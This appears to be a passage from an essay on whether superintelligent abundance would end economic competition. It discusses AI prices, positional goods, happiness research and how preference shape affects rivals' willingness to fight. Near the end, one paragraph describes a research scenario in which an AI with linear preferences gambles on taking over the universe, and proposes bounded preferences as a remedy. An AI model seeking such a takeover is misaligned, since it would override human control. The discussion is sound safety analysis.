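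Chips fall on the other side of Korinek's line from land, because investment can remove a shortage of chip factories but not a shortage of land on Earth. In 2024 an Nvidia Blackwell GB200 cost around $60,000, partly because few factories could make such advanced chips. Korinek was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years, but the rising rent on H100s shows that prices can take longer to fall than one would expect from better designs alone.

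Human attention is harder to expand, because everyone has 24 hours in a day. Trammell observes that most films would not be worth his time, even if he enjoyed them a little and the ticket were free. Appetite and stamina set similar limits, since each meal leaves less room for another. These limits could hold back the rebound in demand for entertainment, however cheap it becomes. They could also reduce demand for human-made services, since people may decline a free concert by human musicians if machines offer a far better way to spend the evening.

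### Services that people want from people

Imas expects scarcity to move partly to what he calls the relational sector, goods and services whose value depends on a person having helped to provide them. Machines could take over a doctor's insurance forms and calls to drug companies, for instance, while patients kept paying to hear a diagnosis from a person. His main example is Starbucks, which tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

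Trammell shows how even a weak preference for human work could come to dominate spending. Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods a person has, *L* the amount of human-made goods, and satisfaction

*u* = 10(1 − e<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−*L*</sup>)

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. But if machine-made goods multiply without limit while human labour does not, the share of spending that goes to human work approaches 100 percent. This happens because once people have enough cars and clothes, another car adds almost nothing to their satisfaction, while a little more live music still adds something.

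This is Song's curvature condition in another form. For the machine-made part of Trammell's formula, *ρ* equals *K*, so *ρ* starts below 1 and rises above 1 as *K* grows. If Song's automated good followed the same curve, progress would at first draw resources into making it and lower the rent on land, then later release resources and raise the rent. An early fall in rents would therefore be poor evidence about rents in the long run.

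Trammell doubts that spending will shift to human work, because his formula assumes a fixed range of machine-made goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that once people have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want, they will spend everything on singers. They would have been wrong, because later generations invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. His central prediction is that spending on human performers will stay negligible, though he told Patel that "it could go either way".

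Imas replies that performers are too narrow a category. By his count, teaching, care, hospitality and similar work already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He accepts that labour's share of income may shrink and that land, energy and compute may absorb much income, but he expects human work to remain a substantial part of the economy. His broader category is better for judging demand for human contact, though it includes many people whom customers might gladly replace. Imas says economists lack the data to tell which ones, because nobody has measured how much more people would pay to keep a human in each kind of job.

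### Falling AI prices and rising AI spending

AI is an early test of the rebound. Developers usually charge for a model's output by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, but flagship prices showed no clear downward trend, because models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that do not.

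Token prices can mislead because a better model may need fewer tokens for the same job. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead tracks the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and finds that it falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives roughly the same range. In one of its examples, reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell by only about two thirds.

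The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in July that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, up from $39 billion in 2025, and that spending on generative models alone would rise by 117 percent. If the price of a given capability fell to between a fifth and a tenth of its earlier level over the same period, buyers of generative models would get roughly 11 to 22 times as much capability for a little over twice the money. On these figures, demand grew by more than enough to offset the fall in price.

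Total spending on AI is also rising. Gartner (2026) separately forecast in May that all AI spending, including chips, servers and services, would grow by 47 percent to $2.59 trillion in 2026, which implies about $1.76 trillion in 2025. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that their third-quarter investment was 84 percent higher than a year earlier, and that Microsoft would have planned to spend $5 billion more in 2026 if other companies had delivered capacity on time.

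AI in 2026 is therefore cheap per unit and getting cheaper, but it is not abundant, because supplying it takes more and more chips, buildings and power. The figures do not isolate the effect of price, because models also improved, and some customers paid for abilities that nobody could buy in 2025. Much of the investment also relies on future demand that may not arrive.

Early signs suggest that the rebound has limits. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The average price that American businesses on its platform paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. In August, the top 1 percent of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent. Ramp's chief economist said that developers had lowered prices and that many companies were steering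 employees towards cheaper models, which had become good enough for most of their work. The top spenders did not buy enough extra AI to make up for the lower price, though a few months of restraint are weak evidence about the next decade, because businesses need time to find new uses for a cheaper input.

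## Goods whose value depends on having more than others

Premise 2 is that people mainly compete for goods that superintelligence would make cheap. Land and status are exceptions. Engineers might eventually make more land available, but they can't give everyone higher status than everyone else.

### What makes a good positional

A good is positional to the extent that its value to the owner comes from others having less of it. First place in a race is purely positional, because the title would be worth nothing if the organisers declared every runner the winner.

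Land is scarce, but people can want it for reasons unrelated to rank. If engineers made a second planet habitable, a family that wanted a hectare for an orchard could find one more easily, and the trees would bear the same fruit however much land the neighbours had. But a race open to the inhabitants of both planets would still have only one winner. The second planet could hold its own race, but the winner would be the champion of only one of the two planets.

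One way to tell whether a good's value depends on having more than others is to ask whether anyone would be better off if everyone had twice as much of it. Doubling everyone's medical care would help patients, but doubling every candidate's marks in an entrance exam would leave the same people with the places. Many goods have both kinds of value. A car gets its owner to work whatever their colleagues drive, but it impresses those colleagues only if their cars are worse.

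The economist Fred Hirsch made the idea well known in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He used "positional" more broadly, to include things that crowding spoils, such as a quiet stretch of coast. More coast would relieve the crowding, so the coast is merely scarce under the narrower definition. Hirsch summed up the problem as "What each of us can achieve, all cannot." One graduate can get ahead by taking a further degree, but if all graduates take one, employers start to expect it and applicants study longer to get the same jobs. Hirsch thought that as growth met people's material wants, they would compete harder for position.

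### Keynes's two kinds of need

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, had already drawn a similar distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever the situation of others, but feel relative needs only if meeting them "lifts us above" other people. He thought growth could satisfy the absolute needs, perhaps sooner than anyone expected, but that the relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living.

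Keynes's conclusion that humanity might solve its economic problem within a hundred years covers only absolute needs. For relative needs, he relied on a change in morals. Once accumulating wealth no longer served a social purpose, he expected people to see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. He thought some people would still pursue wealth, but others would no longer praise them for it.

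Keynes was right about growth. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, finds the rich countries on course to reach or exceed his forecast by 2030. There is less evidence of the change in morals he expected. According to Skidelsky, in *Keynes's Mistake*, the top of society worked shorter hours than the bottom in Keynes's day, but the wealthy have since begun to work longer, especially in the United States and Britain. Skidelsky thinks this is because talented people without a fortune now have to work ever harder for the status that a fortune used to bring without effort. That may be so, but a highly paid lawyer also gives up more money than a cleaner by taking an afternoon off, so long hours at the top do not prove that people are competing for rank.

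### Wasteful races

The economist Robert Frank has long studied what happens when everyone competes for position at once. If one family builds a larger house, the neighbours' houses seem smaller, although they haven't changed. Frank calls this a positional externality, because the builder gains standing and ignores the standing that the neighbours lose. Each neighbour then has a reason to build a larger house too. The families may all end up in the same order as before, with less left over for things that visitors don't see, such as savings or a shorter working week.

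Making poor people richer can intensify such a race. In Cattin's model, people who care about their rank in the income distribution buy status goods to display it, so when the incomes of the poor rise, the rich have to buy more of these goods to stay visibly ahead. But if a few monopolists supply the goods, the rich pay higher prices instead of buying a greater variety. A handbag that costs $50 to make and sells for $50,000 uses up few resources. Most of the price is a transfer to the seller, so spending on status can be much larger than the value of the resources it wastes.

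### The matter duplicator

In Williams's 1958 science-fiction story *Business as Usual, During Alterations*, aliens leave machines on Earth that copy any object at the push of a button, including other copying machines. The aliens expect the machines to destroy a society built on competition and scarcity.

The narrator, John Thomas, manages a department store. When a colleague starts copying ten-dollar bills, Thomas stops taking cash and sells on credit. He sells a $98.75 cocktail gown for $1.98. In the morning he sells duplicators for about $20 each, but by evening he can't keep selling them at $1.50.

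Competition returns by the end of the day, and Thomas calls it "the same old rat race, only twice as furious." A supermarket owner plans a shop with a single sample of every fancy food in the world, because customers who can copy any dish will soon be sick of eating the same one. A spokesman for the car industry says it needs about six times as many engineers, draftsmen and designers as it has. Thomas realises that his store will need a constant supply of handmade models to copy, and will probably have to pay royalties on them.

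Novelty has become scarce in the story, but that does not prove that rivalry would survive free goods. A diner who is tired of pickled hummingbird tongues wants another dish whether or not the neighbours have it, and more cooks could provide one. A superintelligence could invent dishes and cars as easily as the duplicator copies them, and the rat race that Thomas describes would then end.

The gown is a better example of a positional good, though Williams gives it little attention. When its price falls by 98 percent, a customer who wants to look elegant gains, but one who wants a dress the other guests can't afford no longer has one by the afternoon. No later invention can give every guest a dress that the others can't afford.

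If abundance made today's status goods common, people would have to find something else to be exclusive about, which could be originality. Korinek expects that people will still care whether something is the original even when machines can copy it perfectly, partly because originals are scarce and therefore serve as status symbols.

### Status goods in an automated economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a sector to grow around such goods. They divide the future economy into three parts. In the first, machines do whatever work people can measure, at close to the cost of computing. In the second, human experts earn money by checking the machines' work and accepting liability for it. In the third, the "status games economy", people compete for things that somebody has deliberately kept scarce.

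Catalini and colleagues think human labour could become a Veblen good, one that people want more because it is expensive. Sellers would use cryptographic records to prove where a good came from and that a person helped make it. A barista who pours coffee by hand would be giving a performance, and customers would pay for it because it cannot be scaled up. Catalini and colleagues compare this to the change in painting after the camera made accurate pictures cheap. Painters turned to Impressionism and abstraction, and buyers paid for an individual way of seeing.

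This forecast is based on theory and includes no estimate of how much people would spend. Some of the goods it covers are also not positional. One example is another person's full attention, which people are expected to pay for and which is scarce because nobody can attend to everyone. A patient comforted by one nurse loses nothing when another nurse comforts the patient in the next bed. By contrast, a scarf that someone treasures because only ten exist is positional, since an eleventh would make it worth less.

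Ben Thompson is more optimistic about human work in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), a reply to Patel and Trammell's argument that inequality could become extreme once capital replaces labour. Thompson says that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, and he asks whether it would matter who owns the robots "if every material desire is already met". He expects people to keep wanting human podcasters, artists and lovers, and thinks good AI art will make human art more valuable.

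As evidence, Thompson points to OpenAI's video app Sora, which had dropped to 59th place in the App Store, behind at least ten social apps built around people. One app's ranking is weak evidence about the next century. His example of courtship is more persuasive, because it is hard to imagine people losing interest in it. He expects courtship to support an economy of its own, because he thinks nobody will impress a partner with goods mass-produced by robots.

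Courtship is also a contest, however, because two people who want to marry the same person cannot both succeed, even if each has a mansion. If human-made gifts impress potential partners, the suitor who can afford more of them may have an advantage. So a lasting preference for human company could keep people employed and still leave relative income important.

### The arithmetic of comparison

Thompson himself believes that happiness depends more on how people compare with others than on how much they have. A simple formula shows what this would mean for a society that became a hundred times richer. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

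*u* = (1 − *a*) ln *c* + *a* ln(*c*/*C*)

Here *c* is the person's consumption, *C* is average consumption, and *a* is the weight the person gives to relative position, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who cares about nothing else. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of consumption counts the same.

If everyone's consumption rises a hundredfold, the first term goes up by (1 − *a*) × ln 100, or about 4.6 × (1 − *a*). The second term doesn't change, because *c* and *C* rise by the same factor. A person with *a* = 0.5 gets half as much satisfaction from the growth as someone who never compares their consumption with others', and a person with *a* = 1 gets none.

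Unequal growth can make people worse off. If the two people whose incomes rise from 1 and 10 to 100 and 10,000 consume all of it, average consumption rises from 5.5 to 5,050. The formula simplifies to ln *c* − *a* ln *C*, so the poorer person's satisfaction changes by about 4.6 − 6.8*a*. This is a gain if *a*, the weight they give to comparison, is below about 0.68. Above that, they are worse off despite being a hundred times richer.

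If the richer person's income falls from 10,000 to 1,000, the average drops to 550 and the poorer person's satisfaction rises by about 2.2*a*. With *a* = 0.5, this is as good as tripling the poorer person's consumption while the average stays the same. On this formula, relative position matters to welfare whenever *a* is above zero, even in a society without poverty.

The result depends on the formula's assumption that people compare themselves by the ratio of their own consumption to the average. If the poorer person cared about rank instead, none of these changes would matter, because that person is second of two in every case.

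The formula can also reproduce Frank's wasteful race. Suppose everyone has 16 waking hours to divide between work and leisure, earns the same hourly wage, and adds the logarithm of leisure hours to *u*. Each person works 8 hours, because nobody can change the average alone. If *a* = 0.5 and everyone could agree on a shorter day, they would choose 5 hours and 20 minutes. The wage drops out of the calculation, so making everyone a hundred times more productive would not shorten the working day. Full automation would end the work, but people could still overspend on whatever replaced it to get ahead.

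### Survey choices between absolute and relative income

The obvious way to find *a* is to ask people. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, had 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health choose between a world where they earn $50,000 a year and everyone else earns $25,000, and one where they earn $100,000 and everyone else earns $200,000. Prices are the same in both. Harvard Magazine reports that 48 percent rejected the second world, where everyone, including themselves, was richer.

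If we treat others' income as the average, the poorer world scores higher on the formula when *a* is above one third. About half the respondents therefore behaved as if they gave comparison more than a third of the weight, but their answers don't show how much more. People with *a* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.9 would both choose the poorer world, but only those with *a* = 0.9 would lose from the move to incomes of 100 and 10,000.

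People care more about outdoing others on some goods than on others. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Mea Culpa* collects later surveys, including one in which a random sample of Swedes cared a lot about having a higher income and a better car than others, but much less about having more leisure or a safer car. Another survey found houses and cars more positional than holidays and insurance, although how people compared with others mattered for all four. Frank's theory depends on this difference, since people would overspend on cars only if they minded being behind on cars more than on leisure.

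Hypothetical choices have no consequences for the people making them, and may reflect how people understand a puzzle more than how they live. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* uses new surveys and evidence on actual choices to argue that people pursue real income and would not actually give it up for rank. But actual choices are also hard to interpret. People who buy a small house in a rich district may not foresee how soon they will start comparing it with the larger ones next door.

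### Neighbours' earnings

Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, avoids both problems by using people's reports of their own happiness. He matched an American survey that interviewed the same people in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94 to average earnings in areas of about 150,000 inhabitants. The sample was 8,944 adults in couples, according to the World Database of Happiness.

In Luttmer's simplest regression, doubling a household's own income is associated with a rise of about 0.14 points on a happiness scale from 1 to 7, and doubling average income in the area is associated with a fall of the same size. Taken literally, these figures imply that *a* equals 1, so nobody becomes happier when everyone's income doubles. But the estimate for local income is imprecise, and an *a* of about 0.6 is also consistent with it. Luttmer says only that the two effects are of about the same order of magnitude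 in his fuller analysis.

Luttmer tested two other possible explanations for the negative effect of neighbours' earnings. One is that people in prosperous places expect more before they call themselves happy, so he also used measures that such a shift in meaning should affect less, and found similar results. The other is that unhappy people move to rich areas, but the effect remained when he followed the same individuals over time.

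The most important alternative explanation for premise 2 is that rich neighbours push up the price of housing, so people compete for something scarce without any need for envy. But rising prices should hurt renters more than owners, and Luttmer found no difference between them. The effect of rich neighbours was stronger among people who socialised more with them, and it came mostly through people's dissatisfaction with their finances rather than with other parts of life such as family.

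Luttmer also found that people were less happy when neighbours with the same level of education earned more, but hardly reacted to the earnings of neighbours with a different level. If this carried over to an automated economy, a few people with enormous fortunes might reduce other people's happiness less than a cousin with a slightly larger income would. The formula would then need the average of a person's own circle in place of *C*, and the 10,000 might not be part of the calculation.

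### Colleagues' salaries

People choose where they live, so a study of neighbours can never fully separate cause from coincidence. Card, Mas and colleagues ran an experiment instead, reported in *Inequality at Work* (2011). In 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper launched a website where anyone could look up the pay of any California state employee. The researchers e-mailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site. Some days later they surveyed all employees at those campuses, including those they had not e-mailed.

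The e-mail raised the share of people who had used the site from about 20 percent to nearly 50 percent. Four fifths of the new users said they had looked up colleagues in their own department. Among people paid below the median for their department and type of job, those who got the e-mail were less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and more likely to say they would look for another job. The e-mail did not make people paid above the median more satisfied.

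The fall in satisfaction points to a dislike of being behind. A purely self-interested employee on low pay might have welcomed the news that colleagues earn more, because it suggests room for a rise. The main weakness is that only about one in five employees answered the survey.

Two findings matter for a richer society. First, learning about the gap made the people below less satisfied without making the people above more satisfied, so comparison lowered satisfaction overall. Second, people's reactions depended more on their rank than on the size of the gap. If that holds generally, cutting the richer person's income from 10,000 to 1,000 would do little to make the poorer person more satisfied, because they would still rank second.

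Other evidence suggests that the source of an income gap matters. Kuhn and co-authors (2011), cited by Card and colleagues, found that people are no less happy when their neighbours win the lottery. A colleague's higher salary can feel like the employer's judgement of one's own worth, unlike a neighbour's lottery prize. Under full automation, incomes would come from ownership and transfers, which may seem more like luck than merit. People might envy such incomes less, or resent them more for being undeserved.

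### The Easterlin dispute

The economist Richard Easterlin noticed in 1974 that richer people within a country tend to be happier than poorer people, but average happiness does not seem to rise as the country grows richer. He concluded that happiness depends on relative income, not absolute income. This is what the formula predicts with *a* = 1, where each person wants more than the others but growth for everyone brings no gain.

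Economists still disagree about whether happiness rises with income over the long run. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) found that absolute income matters more to happiness than relative income. In 2020, Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor repeated that long-run growth rates of income and happiness are not significantly related. They accused critics of relying on comparisons between countries at a single time, or on short-term ups and downs, when happiness does move with the economy.

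Part of the difficulty is that the effect is small. If Luttmer's figure for a household's own income is right and *a* is 0.5, a fourfold rise in everyone's income would increase average happiness by only about 0.14 points on his seven-point scale. Other changes in a country over several decades could easily hide an increase that small, so a flat line doesn't show that *a* equals 1.

None of this evidence comes from a society like the one in Bostrom's argument. No country has been a hundred times richer than today's rich countries, so nobody has tested whether each doubling of income still matters as much at that level. In every society studied so far, a higher relative income also helps people get a house near a good school, a better lawyer or a safer old age. If some of the distress at being behind comes from these practical disadvantages, that distress might fade once they disappeared.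 But people with nothing else left to want might also think about rank all the time. The studies support only the conclusion that many people in the richest societies so far still care about their relative position, and that growth has not obviously stopped them from caring.

### Competing on many ladders

A society can have more than one ranking. Melting Asphalt's *The Economics of Social Status* points out that a person can have low status at work and high status at church without feeling any contradiction. The Cato Institute published a similar argument about a champion high-school quarterback in a football-mad Texas town. The professional star Peyton Manning is far better and far more famous, but he is never around, so the teenager still feels like the local star.

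The number of first places can therefore grow, even though each contest has only one. If 1,000 people compete in a single ranking, one comes first, but if they split into 100 clubs of ten, 100 do. If each person joins 20 clubs of ten, each ranking its members on a talent unrelated to the others, about 88 percent will come first in at least one.

Tarko, in *Polycentric status contests* (2026), gives an economic reason to expect this. He starts from Hirsch and Frank's worry that positional contests become more prominent as societies grow richer, and that rich societies may be less peaceful than people assume. But when positional goods become expensive, people have an incentive to supply substitutes. If one club charges high fees because everyone wants to join, someone can found another. Tarko's model predicts that markets will tend to break up the worst status hierarchies into competing ones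 and eliminate some positional goods. He thinks governments often do the opposite by propping up a single hierarchy.

The same process limits what sellers could earn in the status games economy that Catalini and colleagues describe. An artist can promise to make only 100 prints but cannot stop other artists from making the same promise.

Some evidence fits the idea that people compare themselves with a small group around them. Luttmer's respondents compared themselves with neighbours of similar education, and four fifths of the new users of the salary website looked up their own department. Frank's early work on wages makes the same assumption. In his model, a firm full of highly paid workers has to pay an ordinary worker extra to accept a place near the bottom.

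But technology can also give people far more people to compare themselves with. Thompson grew up in a small town in Wisconsin, where taking his first flight at about ten gave him some status because many of his friends had never flown. A child there can now open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. He argues that such comparisons have made people feel worse off, and thinks it would help if the very rich moved to other parts of the galaxy, out of everyone else's sight.

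Money can also merge the separate hierarchies. If the richest player can buy victory, as in Astral Codex Ten's example of the artificial bodies, the same person may come first in all 20 clubs. Separate hierarchies make relative income less important only if members prevent people from using money to win.

Rankings are hardest to escape when they include the whole society. *Some status games are worth playing* describes the economist Roger Congleton's theory, which distinguishes contests within small groups from "macro-status" games, in which a society ranks everyone by a measure such as wealth, ancestry or religious zeal. People can leave a local chess club they dislike, but if they refuse to dress for success they may lose income as well as status, so they keep playing games they privately resent.

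### Harmless contests and altered wishes

Congleton also argues that competition for status can benefit people outside the contest. Scientists competing for prestige produce knowledge for others, and competing athletes entertain spectators. But duels and street races put other people at risk, and societies have gradually suppressed them. He thinks societies tend to move towards more useful contests, though nothing guarantees it.

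Superintelligence would weaken part of this defence. If machines can make every discovery sooner, a race between human scientists adds no new knowledge. The contest would have to be worth holding for its own sake, like the games that Bostrom expects to fill people's time. That condition is fairly easy to meet, which suggests that much of the competition left after full automation could be pleasant. People would still be competing for relative position, so this fits the claim that rank would do no harm much better than the claim that nobody would care about it.

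Bostrom supposes that people in a plastic utopia could remove their wish to be ahead of others. Anyone who did so would have an *a* of zero and would get the full benefit of growth. Keynes hoped that changing morals would achieve something similar, but his forecast is a reason not to assume that people will give up rivalry as soon as they can afford to.

Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), thinks Bostrom underrates the limits that positional goods and other people's wills place on any utopia. He expects beings that can copy themselves, including AI systems, to start evolving. If some lineages reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits responsible, they will fill whatever space they can reach and compete for what is left. He does not expect the competition to be hostile, since evolution often favors cooperation, and he accepts that some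 futures would avoid it. But he guesses that those futures would be unstable, because a single lineage that multiplied exponentially would be enough to restart the competition. Even people who no longer cared about rank could then lose ground to the newcomers.

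## Whether people's wants run out as they grow richer

Premise 3 is that people's wants for cheap goods run out. The wish to outrank others cannot run out for everyone at once, but the premise might still hold for things people want for their own sake, such as food, living space or years of life.

Economists call the benefit of one more unit of something its marginal utility, which diminishes when each unit adds less than the one before. A first coat keeps its owner warm, a second is useful while the first is drying, and a twentieth is of little use. Few people doubt that the marginal utility of ordinary spending diminishes. But wants can weaken without ever running out, and how fast they weaken strongly affects how rivals behave.

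### Bounded, logarithmic and linear preferences

With bounded preferences, satisfaction approaches a ceiling as resources grow, so further resources eventually add almost nothing. With logarithmic preferences, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. With linear preferences, doubling resources doubles satisfaction. The table gives an example of each, where *w* is a person's resources. The rows use different units of satisfaction, so only figures within a row are comparable.

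| Preference | Satisfaction | Gain from 100 to 200 | Gain from 1 million to 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 1 − e<sup>−*w*/100</sup> | 0.23 | almost 0 |
| Logarithmic | ln *w* | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Linear | *w* | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Premise 3 is literally true only if preferences are bounded. A person with logarithmic preferences whose income rose from 1 to 100 would gain as much again if it rose from 100 to 10,000. However, a version of the argument that abundance calms competition still works with logarithmic preferences, even though wants never run out under them.

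### Splitting a prize or fighting for it

Suppose two rivals each hold 1 unit of resources, and a new technology makes another 1,000,000 units available. They can split the new units evenly or fight for all of them, in which case the loser keeps only its original unit. To keep the numbers round, this example leaves the original unit out of each rival's winnings.

For a rival with logarithmic preferences (base 10), the whole prize is worth 6, half of it about 5.7, and the loser's single unit 0. If the chance of winning is *p*, fighting is worth 6*p* on average, so the rival prefers the even split unless *p* is above 5.7/6, or about 95 percent. With a prize of 10¹², fighting is worth 12*p* and the even split about 11.7, so the threshold rises to about 97.5 percent.

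A rival with linear preferences fights whenever its chance of winning is above about 50 percent, whichever prize is on offer. But if a rival has bounded preferences and half the prize would fully satisfy it, it has practically no reason to fight at any odds.

This is the strongest argument that abundance calms competition. If the prize were only 10, a logarithmic rival would need about a 70 percent chance of winning to justify attacking. A larger prize makes a half share more valuable compared with defeat, so the rival needs better odds. This also protects against some overconfidence, because a logarithmic rival must feel almost sure of winning before it attacks, while a linear rival only has to think its odds are slightly better than even.

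Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published similar calculations in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In its example, two great powers with logarithmic preferences compete for 10,000 units of resources, and the loser again keeps 1. At even odds, each would be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the contest, so 5,000 each is a very good deal for both. If the odds are uneven, the likely winner would need a larger share to accept a deal. With a 99 percent chance of winning, it would need at least 91 percent of the resources.

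The calming effect also depends on how badly the loser fares. If the prize is *V* and the loser keeps *L*, the logarithmic threshold is

*p* = 1 − log 2 / log(*V*/*L*)

Only the ratio of *V* to *L* matters. If every winner practised epsilon-magnanimity and gave the loser 0.1 percent of the prize, the ratio would be 1,000 however large the prize became, and the threshold would stay at about 90 percent. If the loser got 10 percent, the threshold would be 70 percent. So a bigger prize makes logarithmic rivals more cautious only if the loser's portion grows more slowly than the prize. Guaranteeing the loser a comfortable outcome also makes rivals less afraid to fight, unless the guarantee is large enough to satisfy them completely.

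Linear rivals can still have good reasons to avoid a fight. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, their threshold rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. If they agree on their chances of winning, they can both gain by dividing the prize in proportion to those chances instead of fighting. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues more generally that agents with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. But relative strength still matters in this kind of compromise, because a rival that doubles its chance of winning can demand twice the share.

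### Drexler's "Paretotopia"

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a thousandfold increase in resources could make fighting over them seem silly. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopian" outcomes are futures in which almost everyone gains and which a wide range of people today would strongly prefer.

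Drexler developed the argument in a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which compares a moderate expansion of resources with a huge one. Suppose two actors each start with half of the total. If the total grows by 50 percent and they share it equally, each has 1.5 times as much as before. If one takes 90 percent instead, it has 2.7 times as much as before and the other has less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, equal sharing gives each 1,000 times as much. An actor who takes 90 percent then has 1,800 times as much as before, but the other still has 200 times as much.

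A very unequal division can therefore leave everyone far richer, which supports the weak claim. The logarithms support the strong claim less than they seem to. Growing a thousandfold is worth about ten doublings, and taking 90 percent of the total instead of half adds 0.85 of a doubling. Taking 90 percent would add the same 0.85 if the total grew by only 50 percent, so abundance doesn't reduce the reward for greed. It does increase what a greedy actor could lose if greed starts a war, but an actor who could take 90 percent safely has as much reason to do so as ever.

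Drexler's partial answer is that people's desire for more wealth may weaken faster than logarithmic utility implies, which values every doubling equally. Most people with $100,000 a year would care more about getting $200,000 than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million, although both are doublings. He adds that his argument needs decision-makers to face one huge step rather than a series of small ones, which is a demanding condition. If growth came in steps of 50 percent, rivals could find each step worth fighting over.

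Leaders would also have to know the gains were coming. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly suggests that leaders who knew how much they stood to gain might care more about enlarging the total than about getting a slightly bigger share. It cites evidence that rising incomes have made war less likely, though that evidence comes from societies far poorer than those in question. Drexler accepts that some people's desire for power over others remains a problem. He thinks unequal actors could still be secure against one another, but leaves most of the argument for that to further research.

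### Who might always want more

Some people hold linear moral views, such as wanting as many good lives as possible and counting each one equally. To them, a second million happy people is as good as the first. Philosophers call such preferences scope-sensitive because they respond to the size of what is at stake. Someone with these preferences may need little for personal comfort and still want every resource in existence for moral ends.

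Selfish wants can be linear too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, and someone who wants 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to collect galaxies, or to see ever more shrines to themselves.

Extra years of life are another want of this kind, which Bostrom raises in a caveat recorded in *Superintelligence 28*. Someone with 80 years to live soon runs out of ways to make each day better. But if money could buy extra years at $40,000 each, $40 million would buy 1,000 years and $80 million would buy 2,000, all equally comfortable. The marginal utility of money would then stop diminishing for anyone who valued each year equally, though it would still diminish for someone who grew tired of living or cared little about the distant future.

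Present behaviour may be a poor guide to which preferences people have, because linear wants can stay hidden while people are poor. An example adapted from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how. Let *x* be the dollars a person spends on food, shelter and luxuries, let *y* be the dollars spent on simulated copies of that person, and let satisfaction be

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y*

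An extra dollar of ordinary consumption adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches 400, so a person with less than $400 buys no copies. A person with $1 million spends $400 on ordinary consumption and $999,600 on copies. Anyone who had seen this person only when they had less than $400 would conclude that their wants were running out.

Forethought's researchers use this reasoning to predict that the very rich will spend mostly on the wants that weaken most slowly. They also describe evidence against this prediction. People today seem to divide their budgets between personal and moral goals in fairly fixed proportions, and rarely shift money towards charity when they learn that a charity does a lot of good per dollar. If people still did this once they were very rich, they would not spend everything on a single linear want.

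Billionaires today give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. *Convergence and Compromise* puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that yields $800 billion a year, of which they give away around $50 billion, or about 6 percent. We can't infer from this what they want the rest for. A billionaire who reinvests may want more wealth, want to keep control of a company, or have nothing else to buy.

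AI systems could also have linear preferences, though this may depend partly on how people build them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) imagines a system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and has an even chance of taking over the universe. To stop it from trying, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe. The paper recommends training systems to have bounded preferences instead. In one example, such a system would turn down the same gamble for a payment worth $394, provided it thought there was a 51 percent chance that people would pay. The proposal would not restrain a system that was more confident of winning than of being paid, and the training methods are still at an early stage.

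### A vast and finite number of stars

Space might seem big enough to satisfy even these agents. Bostrom and colleagues mention 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, which, divided equally among 8 billion people, is between 125 million and 12.5 billion each. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a higher figure of 10²¹ stars, based on about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars each.

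Nobody with bounded wants could use up such a share of the reachable stars. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that these stars could support roughly 10³⁵ biological human lives over the rest of the universe's lifespan, or at least around 10⁵⁸ digital minds. But a person who wants as many good lives as possible has a use for every star, since half as many stars would mean roughly half as many lives. For that person, stars could never be abundant. And because the total is finite, one such person's gain is eventually another's loss.

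The supply of resources from space would grow slowly because the distances are so large. According to Forethought, probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade, but would need 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies within range. Today, hardly anyone would give up much for a claim on those galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this could change if people expected to live extremely long lives, because they might live to benefit. Life-extending technology could therefore lead more people to compete for distant resources.

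### Trade between modest and unlimited aims

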